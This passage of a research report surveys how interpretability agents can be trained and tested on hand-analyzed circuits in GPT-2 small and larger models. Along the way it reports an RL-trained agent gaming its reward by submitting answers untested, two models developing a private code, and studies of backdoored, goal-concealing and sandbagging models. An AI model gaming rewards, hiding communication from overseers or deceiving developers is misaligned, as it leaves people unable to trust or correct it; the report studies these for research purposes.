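| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 3 of 3 |
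| Country and capital | 753 | 650 | No published circuit |

Altogether, the circuits include 42 of the 44 published components. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the circuits are large and the count ignores extra components. If the 3,000 candidate connections were spread evenly, each component would send out about 19 of them. A random selection of 628 connections would then miss all 19 from a given component only about 1 percent of the time, so a random circuit would probably also include all seven components of the pronoun circuit.

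Khadka's other checks are more convincing. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of zero, and removing the program's circuit from the full model destroyed the behavior. The program also did more than follow the importance estimates it was given, since on nine of ten behaviors its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-ranked connections.

Some of what the program learned carried over to new behaviors. Khadka also trained copies of it from scratch on each new behavior, for more than twice as long as the extra training, and their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. But ACDC, which learns nothing from one behavior to the next, found smaller circuits than the program did on nine of ten behaviors. For indirect object identification, ACDC kept 211 connections and the program kept 1,123, although the program's circuit was somewhat more faithful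 (0.96 against 0.90).

The program needs about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 small for each behavior, while ACDC averages about 8,300. But training the program took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to prune roughly 100 new behaviors before it saved any computation, even without the extra training. Khadka also left out induction, one of the best-studied mechanisms, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate connections.

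### Language models trained to explain activations

Other researchers train language models to describe a network's activations (the values it computes internally) in words. They need questions with known answers for this training, but have found ways to get them without analyzing any circuits.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations, using known facts about the text that produced them as the correct answers. For example, the oracle is asked "What is the assistant's tone?" when the other model's instructions specified a tone. It is also asked whether a review is positive, or which words came before or after the activations. These tasks gave about a million examples, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

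Karvonen and colleagues then asked the oracles about things that never appeared in the text. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, versus 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On facts about invented people that a model had learned in training, accuracy for the open-weight models rose from about 5 percent before oracle training to 14 percent after. The oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence. Their answers also do not show how they were reached or which components of the other model were involved, so Karvonen and colleagues say that using oracles gives up mechanistic understanding for convenience.

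*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to mechanisms. In one of its tasks, a model has to predict whether activation patching will change another model's answer, and to what. It receives a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", the place where the patch will go, and the activation to insert, which might come from a sentence about Rome. Running the experiment gives the correct prediction, so no person has to label anything.

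After training, the language model Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the results of patching a copy of itself 64 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the same results, reached 54 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that models have some advantage in explaining themselves. But each patch covered about a quarter of the layers, so a correct prediction gives little information about any single component.

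In another task, a model is trained to describe features of a sparse autoencoder, using existing automatic descriptions as the right answers. These labels are noisy, but the trained model's descriptions predicted when the features were active slightly better than the labels did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43. Random labeling errors seem to have partly averaged out over so many examples. That would be much less likely with a few dozen hand-analyzed circuits, especially if the errors came from the same misleading tool.

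Li and colleagues call their method data-efficient because 1,024 features per layer were enough to reach 71 to 89 percent of the final scores. That is still about 32,000 labeled features, more than 200 times the 143 components in the six published circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected.

Researchers can also train a network to have a chosen behavior and use that behavior as the known answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with many copies of one language model. In one group, 28 models answer math questions correctly only when given a password. The method then trains one small set of extra weights, which can be added to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behavior. The paper tests this on copies that were not used to train these weights. The approach resembles training on semi-synthetic circuits, except that the known answer is the model's behavior rather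 than the mechanism that produces it.

Two other methods use no labels. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), one network compresses a language model's activations into a few concepts, and another predicts the text that follows from those concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have one model describe an activation in words and a second rebuild the activation from the description. The first model's reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The descriptions eventually preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, but they can still contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions.

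Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that supervised methods are limited to training on facts about activations that researchers already know. Their own method does not have this limit, but it describes what an activation represents, not the steps that produced it.

### A language-model agent with an answer key

Nobody seems to have trained a general interpretability agent on human analyses. The agent that Haklay and colleagues tested is an ordinary Claude model with instructions and tools. Such models have trained on human analyses in a loose sense, because their training data includes the published papers. But they learned the text, not how to do the experiments.

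The closest attempt is *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?*, a hackathon project built in under 48 hours. It used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to find attention heads. The agent can list the heads that look most important, remove a head and measure the effect, and submit an answer. The reward depends partly on whether the submitted head is the known one.

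The first task was to find the main induction head in a two-layer model. Initially the agent almost never submitted anything, so it had no rewards to learn from. After a short round of imitating correct examples, followed by reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 79 percent of trials. But the answer was always the same head, and the agent had learned to look up the top-ranked head and submit it. It removed a head to test it in only about 6 percent of trials.

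The developer then changed the reward so that the agent would get full credit only if it had removed the submitted head and seen the behavior weaken:

| Reward for a correct answer without this test | Trials with a submission | Trials in which the agent removed a head | Correct and tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly positive | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Zero, with a large bonus for removing heads | 2% | 96% | 0% |
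| A later version, with a message telling the agent what to submit | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Under the first reward, the agent named the right head in 83 percent of trials but never tested it before answering. A benchmark that scored only the answer would have counted those trials as successes. Under the second reward, the agent kept running tests to collect the bonus and almost never gave an answer.

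The last result shows little skill at investigation, because once the agent had tested all the candidates, the message included both the next tool to use and the head to submit. Imitation alone had raised the success rate to 95 percent, and reinforcement learning added only about three percentage points. When the developer varied which head was correct, the agent learned to test or to submit, but not to do both in the right order. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it solved no trials.

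A larger model might do much better, but the problem with the reward would remain. If an agent can get most of the reward by naming the right component, training gives it little incentive to run the experiment that would test its answer.

A simpler approach is to put a complete human analysis in the agent's prompt as an example. There seems to be no published test of whether this helps. Researchers could test it by giving one agent the full history of the indirect object analysis, including the early knockouts that used the wrong average, and giving a second agent a prompt of the same length with only general advice on experiments. Both would then explain unfamiliar semi-synthetic circuits. The example would have taught the first agent something useful if it chose better contrast prompts than the second, but only vocabulary if it began calling unrelated heads "name movers".

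### Overfitting and reward gaming

Training on a narrow set of cases can make a model worse at the task it is supposed to learn. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further, specialized training can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts. The tests use models with secret words, where a blind spot could hide the word the oracle is supposed to reveal.

More varied training data seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each, and most scores improved when the task of predicting nearby text replaced over half of the other examples. Hand-analyzed circuits offer much less variety, so an agent trained on the circuits in GPT-2 small could learn that late attention heads usually copy something to the output, and stop checking because that guess is right often enough in that model.

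The questions also have to be answerable from the evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that an earlier set of training questions often asked about things that are hard to recover from the activations, which may reward guessing. It proposes splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part, so that the oracle cannot answer just by reconstructing the nearby text.

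Human analyses can reward guessing in the same way if they include claims that the agent's tools cannot test. For instance, an agent rewarded for repeating Wang and colleagues' guess about why GPT-2 small has negative name movers would learn to invent purposes for components. A training set should reward only claims that an experiment supports and that the agent could check itself.

Rewards without human labels have their own problems. In some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate, apparently because the two models had developed a private code. The team avoided this by first training both models on readable summaries, but expects the problem to return with enough further training. MechRL's reward could also favor a circuit that matches GPT-2 small's predictions through different steps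 than the model normally uses.

### Using the same cases for training and testing

Once an agent has trained on a mechanism, that mechanism can no longer be used to test how well the agent does on unfamiliar ones. Holding out some of a circuit's components is not enough, because knowing the roles of some components makes the roles of the others easier to guess. For example, an agent that knows head 9.6 is a name mover can easily guess what head 9.9 does.

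Circuits for different tasks can share heads. Five of the eight heads in the published acronym circuit (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) also belong to the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification. MechRL trained on one of these tasks and tested on the other. Its program could not recognize individual heads, because it receives a component's layer and type but not its number. A language model does receive the number, so if it had learned that 9.9 copies names, it could guess that 9.9 copies letters in the acronym task without running an experiment. A strict test would therefore need to change the model being analyzed as well as the task.

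Splitting the cases also makes the results less precise. If an agent is right about 80 percent of the time, a test on all 163 components in the benchmark by Khan and colleagues has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Using half for training raises the margin to about nine. Some cases also have to be set aside for tuning the agent's confidence. An agent will probably do better on cases it trained on than on new ones, so tuning on the training cases would leave its confidence too high.

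Repeated use can make test cases less reliable even if no agent trains on them. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of an agent, each of which explains 60 percent of components correctly, and tests them all on the ten-component circuit from Llama-3-8B. If their results are independent, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one version gets nine or more right. If the team published only that version's score, it would report at least 90 percent accuracy for an agent that is right 60 percent of the time.

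Choosing an agent that has never seen the case helps temporarily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method by having an agent investigate a model with a hidden objective. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know the paper that described the objective, but a later model may well know it.

The easiest way to reduce the conflict is to train on generated circuits, which take little effort to replace, and keep the hand-analyzed ones for testing. Researchers would also hold back some generated circuits and test the agent on both kinds before and after training. If only the scores on generated circuits improved, the agent would have learned how people build artificial circuits rather than how to explain the ones that arise in ordinary training.

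## How many mechanisms have been analyzed, and how far they resemble those of frontier models

Reserving hand-analyzed cases for testing works only if there are enough of them and success on them predicts success on the models people most want to understand. Nobody seems to have published a complete list of these cases, so counting them requires compiling one.

### An inventory

The table lists 22 cases in which people located components of a trained network and explained at least some of their roles. It leaves out compiled and semi-synthetic models, and most analyses that repeat a task in a second model, such as that of the indirect object circuit in Pythia-160M. The last column gives the strongest check each explanation has passed, though some of these checks are weak.

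| Task | Model | Parameters | Components | Roles explained? | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of two numbers | Recurrent network | 10 | 2 neurons | Yes | Error rate derived from the weights |
| Largest of four numbers | One-layer transformer | Under 1 million | 1 head | Yes | Proof of a minimum accuracy |
| Modular addition | One-layer transformer | About 0.2 million | 4 heads, 1 MLP | Yes | Formulas replaced 433 neurons |
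| Balanced parentheses | Small transformer | Under 1 million | 3 heads | Mostly | Causal scrubbing (72% to 88%) |
| Repeated text (induction) | Two-layer language model | Under 100 million | A few heads | Yes | Causal scrubbing (86%) |
| Docstrings | Small attention-only model | Under 100 million | 8 heads | Yes | Circuit alone as accurate as the model |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 124 million | 26 heads | Mostly | Circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit difference |
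| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 124 million | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | Yes | More faithful than large random circuits |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 124 million | 8 heads | Yes | Activation patching |
| Pronouns, verb agreement, two kinds of syllogism, multiple choice (5 cases) | GPT-2 small | 124 million | 3 to 12 each | Unevenly | A separate search found 35 of the 36 components |
| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 head | Yes | Explanation covers 77% of the head's effect |
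| Colored objects | GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 27 heads | Yes | A planned repair raised accuracy from 50% to 94% |
| Curves in images | InceptionV1 | About 7 million | 10 neurons and their inputs | Yes | Hand-written weights imitate the neurons |
| Cars in images | InceptionV1 | About 7 million | No agreed list | Revised in 2026 | Ablation |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | 7 billion | 64 heads | Yes, some in doubt | Same circuit works in fine-tuned versions |
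| Adding two numbers | GPT-J | 6 billion | Heads and MLPs | Partly | Fitted waves stand in for activations |
| Adding three numbers | Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 10 | Yes | Removing several components together |
| Multiple choice | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Dozens | Partly | Activation patching |

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) is unusual because it explains one attention head on ordinary text instead of on a single task. It studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had listed as a negative name mover. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the probability of a second "love". Wang and colleagues had seen this behavior only with names, so the head's label in a benchmark based on their paper alone would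 be correct but too narrow.

The best example from a vision model is a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how detectors for short lines combine into detectors for curves. They then set the weights of a new network by hand, and its neurons responded to curves in much the same way. However, Cammarata now rejects part of his own explanation of the car circuit in the same model.

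Under a loose definition, all 22 cases count. A longer search would find more, especially if it included every small network trained on an arithmetic task, and the total would probably be several dozen.

A strict definition might require people to have explained every component in the circuit, and the explanation as a whole to have passed a test that would expose a serious omission. Only three cases in the table meet it: the second-largest of two numbers, the largest of four, and modular addition. The curve detectors come close, but a hand-built imitation doesn't prove that the original works the same way. None of the three networks that meet the definition processes language, and GPT-2 small is more than 500 times as large as the biggest of them.

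Testing an agent doesn't require the strict standard, so the number of usable cases is between three and several dozen. Two recent studies give a better estimate: together they used eleven different tasks that humans had analyzed. Haklay and colleagues used six circuits covering five tasks, because indirect object identification appears twice. Khadka used nine published analyses, three for training and six for testing.

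### Why variants are not separate cases

A researcher can easily produce more cases by rewording a task, but an agent that understands one version will probably understand the rest. Khadka's twelve training behaviors are an example, since they contain four versions each of three mechanisms. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If results on two versions of a task correlate at 0.8, Khadka's twelve behaviors are equivalent to 12/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 3.5, independent behaviors.

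The same correction applies to components within a circuit. The six circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected have 143 components, or about 24 per circuit. Even a correlation of 0.2 within each circuit would make them equivalent to only 26 independent components. For an agent that is right 80 percent of the time, the margin of error would grow from about 7 percentage points to about 15.

Different tasks can also share a mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) compared the circuits for indirect object identification and the colored objects task in GPT-2 Medium and found that they shared about 78 percent of their heads. The model's accuracy on colored objects was only 49.6 percent, apparently because some middle-layer heads that suppress wrong names in the first task weren't suppressing wrong colors in the second.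 Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the first task raised accuracy to 93.7 percent. This strongly supports the explanations of both circuits, but their overlap means that the two tasks are not fully independent cases in a benchmark.

Nine of the 22 cases in the table come from GPT-2 small. An agent could do well on all nine by learning patterns specific to that model. Two cases from different models are therefore more useful than two from the same model, and a task that needs a new kind of mechanism is more useful than another that relies on copying a word.

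### Mechanisms that recur

The low count would matter less if the same few mechanisms appeared in every model. Induction heads are the best evidence that some do. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for them in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The heads appeared at about the point in training when the models suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small attention-only models, changing the architecture so that induction heads formed earlier also made this improvement come earlier, and removing the heads reduced the ability. The evidence in large models was mostly correlational, so it is less certain how much of their behavior depends on induction heads.

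*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and greater-than, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Models of different sizes had similar kinds of heads, although larger models tended to have larger circuits. A list of head numbers from one model is therefore of little use to an agent studying another, but knowledge of the heads' roles may carry over.

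Sun and Toneva compared the circuits that GPT-2 and Pythia models use for indirect object identification and found that they mostly matched within each family but not between the two. A mechanism that recurs at every size within one family may therefore differ from the one that another company's models use.

The evidence from Chinchilla, the largest model in the table at 70 billion parameters, is mixed. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the standard tools to this language model as it answered multiple-choice questions. Patching and attention patterns were still informative, and the team found heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. These heads seemed to pick out the letter by its place in the list, for instance as the third option, but this only partly explained their behavior when the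 team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

Addition is the clearest case of a mechanism from a toy network turning up in a language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and two other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models represent a whole number a by its size together with several waves:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

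The size and a wave form a helix when plotted together. Adding two numbers then works much as it does on the circles that Nanda and colleagues found. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 sits at 0.6 of a turn on the wave with period 10, and 59 sits at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which is the same place as half a turn, where numbers ending in 5 sit. On the wave with period 100, they add up to 0.95 of a turn, which is the place for 95. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with the values the helix predicts, the models could still largely do the sums.

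The periods make sense for numbers written in base ten, whereas the frequencies in the modular addition network were arbitrary results of its starting weights. An agent that had learned the general idea from the toy network would have a good first hypothesis about GPT-J, but it would still have to find the periods, the components that read the waves, and whatever else the model does to add.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

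In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons that do arithmetic in several of the same models and described a much less tidy mechanism. They found a fairly small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern. One neuron might become active when the answer is between 150 and 180 and raise the probability of every number in that range. Another might respond to answers with a certain remainder when divided by 5. The model produces the right answer because more of these neurons support it than any other number, though no neuron computes the sum.

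The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but its activity also repeats with period 10, so it could be one piece of a wave. The difference still matters for a benchmark, because if the reference answer is "adds angles on a helix", a grader could mark an agent wrong for accurately listing what each neuron responds to. The one-sentence helix description also leaves out more. It doesn't predict which sums the model gets wrong, while a list of imperfect rules might.

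A later analysis of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, also found a mixture of methods. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer along one path and computes the last digit along another. The second path contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the method taught in school, in which the 1 is carried.

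### Attribution graphs and the missing three quarters

That result comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced about ten kinds of behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model gets from one prompt to one predicted word.

To make such a graph, the team first trains a second network to imitate the original model's MLP layers, using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They run this network on the prompt with the original model's attention patterns. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove everything that contributes little. A person reads the texts that activate the remaining features, groups similar features and names the groups. Finally, the team tests the resulting explanation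 by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step instead of relying only on a memorized association between Dallas and Austin.

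Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. The researchers add that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

A score on clear cases alone can therefore overstate how well an agent explains behavior in general. Suppose a quarter of all behavior is clear, and an agent correctly explains 80 percent of the clear cases but only 40 percent of the rest. It would score 80 percent on a benchmark of clear cases, but would be right about behavior in general only 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 percent of the time.

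The other three quarters of prompts could still have simple mechanisms. The graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. That explanation is central to indirect object identification, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A prompt that depends on such changes could have a simple mechanism and still produce a useless graph. The figure is also from early 2025 and reflects the judgment of the people who built the method. It shows that the best tool of the time usually failed on a real product, but it doesn't measure how many of that product's mechanisms are simple.

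### How the cases were chosen

Researchers picked most of the cases in the table because they expected to be able to analyze them. A task suited to this kind of analysis has many prompts of the same form, a one-word answer and an obvious way to build a contrast prompt. GPT-2 small also had to be able to do the task, which excludes nearly everything people now use language models for.

According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, frontier models have more complex designs than the models researchers usually study, reason over many steps, use tools, and are far larger. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. Every language-model case in the table concerns a single prediction, usually of one word or number. None covers how a model follows a plan over thousands of words of reasoning, or decides what to do after a tool returns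 an error.

The cases also cover mostly attention heads. Of the 143 components collected by Haklay and colleagues, 139 are attention heads and four are MLPs. People have explained very few MLP layers, even though these layers contain most of the weights in a typical transformer. The most optimistic recent evidence about large models concerns MLP layers.

### An audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B

In October 2026, Cammarata published an estimate of how many functions the MLP neurons have in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. His team counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and called them poles. They estimated that about 90 percent of the poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

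The two sides need separate counts because of how these neurons work. In many current models, a neuron adds to the residual stream

SiLU(g) × u × w

where w is a fixed vector, g and u are two numbers that the neuron computes from its input, and SiLU is a function that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when it is large. The neuron does very little unless g is high enough, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open and u is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its usual vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes "John" in this way on two prompts. One is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other asks who wrote the fourth Gospel.

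That neuron also shows why the number of jobs depends on how a job is defined. The two prompts are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same name to both, so it has two jobs if we count what activates it and one if we count what it does. Counting by what neurons do, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

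Cammarata acknowledges that his score is rough, since it depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. He calls the score a broad pointer and says he kept it partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

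In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed between that estimate and the 90 percent one, so the rise doesn't measure progress. It does show how much such an estimate can depend on these three things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, or experts, in each layer and sends each token to a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on every run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had agents run experiments to write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. Using only a neuron's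 description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Using a model to simulate a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

The 95 percent is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong on 5 percent of the passages where it fires and 5 percent of those where it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only 16 percent of its flags will be right. The simulation result is stronger evidence, because it tests whether the description captures something the model uses.

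### Objections to the audit

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes reactions to Cammarata's essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford objected that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems easier, and Neel Nanda saw little change to the overall picture.

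Nanda's reaction is consistent with his team's earlier change of direction. In December 2025, he and seven co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Readable labels for a model's parts help with some of those problems, but they aren't by themselves a reason to return to the goal of explaining the whole model.

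Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right. Cammarata counts parts that have a recognizable job, while Hilton seems to mean knowing how the parts produce the model's behavior. In ARC's 432-parameter network, for example, labeling every neuron would not have told the researchers how often the network makes mistakes. Neither figure comes with a calculation that others could repeat exactly, and Hilton's is best read as "almost nothing".

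The number of parts is a separate problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many MLP neurons each model must keep active on a token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent, the figure from the Goodfire paper.

| Family (not mixture-of-experts) | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
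|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number in use still rises about twentyfold. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, someone would still have to work out which of about 41 billion pairs affect each other.

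These counts cover everything the model needs to keep its prediction nearly unchanged, including grammar and general context, so a circuit for one behavior could be much smaller. inneratom-ai also credits earlier work from the research organization Transluce, which showed that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Still, the trend suggests that people who study only small models will underestimate how many parts a typical prediction involves.

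inneratom-ai also questions the sparsity figure itself. The Goodfire test left alone an expert that is active on every token. Counting that one too, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. If all the active neurons compete for a place in a single ranking, 12 percent are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router sends them similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, nor yet tested the 90 percent estimate, though a labeling study is planned.

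Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. His team reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as the open-weight Kimi K3, which is much closer to the frontier than any model in the table of hand-analyzed cases. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to their private model designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

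The audit gives limited support to the proposal to test agents on known mechanisms, by making it more plausible that frontier models contain parts that an agent can describe correctly. It doesn't supply new reference answers, because agents wrote the descriptions, and a neuron label is closer to one entry in a circuit analysis than to an account of a mechanism.

### Safety-relevant behaviors without a case

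The table doesn't contain the behaviors people most want explained. There seems to be no hand-analyzed case, even under the loose definition, of a model deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, behaving differently after noticing a test, exploiting a flaw in a grader, working around a restriction on network access, or deceiving its developers to pursue an aim it acquired in ordinary training. GPT-2 small can't do these things, so further work on it wouldn't produce such a case.

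The nearest examples are partial analyses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one direction in the residual stream of each of 13 chat models that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing it stops most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. This doesn't explain how the model decides that a request is harmful. Anthropic's attribution graphs, each covering one prompt or a few, include a jailbreak, a model trained to conceal a goal, and a math problem on which Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to calculate but worked backward from the answer a user had suggested.

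In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) searched for the neurons behind bad behavior that researchers had trained into open models. Some of these models had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a certain trigger. Others had learned to misbehave broadly from narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's output. Comparing each neuron before and after the training helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. The training mostly reused functions the neurons already had. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

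Planted behaviors like these could become useful test cases, because people know what was planted and when. But a behavior added in a short round of training may, like a semi-synthetic circuit, have a simpler mechanism than one that develops over months. The comparison also needs a copy of the model from just before the behavior appeared, which may not exist if the behavior grew gradually.

### An experiment to measure transfer

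Researchers could test whether success on small cases predicts success on large models, but few reference answers exist for large models. One alternative is to grade an explanation by its predictions.

An agent would study a behavior and write an explanation. A second model, given only that text, would predict the results of about 20 interventions, such as removing two heads together or patching a component with its output on a new prompt. People would read several agents' explanations and choose interventions for which the explanations imply different results. Running the interventions gives the correct results to check the predictions against, in a model of any size. Li and colleagues showed that a network can learn to predict patching results without explaining anything, which is why the second model is necessary. Predictions made from the task description alone would show how much an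 agent could score by guessing.

The behaviors should differ in two respects, because a small, crisp case differs from a large, messy one in both. Half would come from GPT-2 small and half from a large open-weight model. Within each half, some would be tasks that researchers consider clean, and the rest would be random places in ordinary text where the model confidently predicts the next word. The following results are invented to show how to read the outcome:

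| Correct predictions | GPT-2 small | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 80% | 75% |
| Random predictions | 50% | 45% |

Here the agent's score falls only five points when the model is larger, but 30 points when the behavior is chosen at random. Researchers would then do better to analyze ordinary behavior in small models than to repeat clean tasks in large ones. If the scores for random predictions in GPT-2 small and clean tasks in the large model were swapped, the advice would be the opposite.

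On the clean tasks in GPT-2 small, graders could also score the explanations against the published analyses. If agents with better explanations did not make better predictions on these tasks, the grading method would be at fault, and its results on the large model would be of little use.

A benchmark also has to rank agents correctly. To test this, researchers would compare many agents' scores on the small cases with their scores on the large model. With 12 agents and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the two rankings largely agree. With 30 agents it runs from about 0.31 to 0.79. The agents would need to be based on different language models, since 30 versions of one model would not be independent. The two agents that did equally well on semi-synthetic circuits but very differently on Llama-3-8B are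 a reason to doubt that the correlation is high.

The same data would show whether each agent's stated confidence, once calibrated on the small cases, stays accurate on the large model without further adjustment. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80 to 45 percent could still be useful if its stated confidence fell to match. If it still stated 80 percent, people would trust it too much on the models where its work is hardest to check.

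## What hand analysis costs and what could replace it

Building a larger collection of hand-analyzed cases would take skilled people a lot of time, though hardly anyone has recorded how long such analyses take. For some purposes, known answers that take less work to produce may do as well.

### Hours and people

There seems to be no published figure for how long Wang and colleagues, a team of five, spent on indirect object identification. The same seems to be true of the work on modular addition and on the other circuits in GPT-2 small. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls circuit interpretation an ad hoc process in which researchers have to work through many sources of data.

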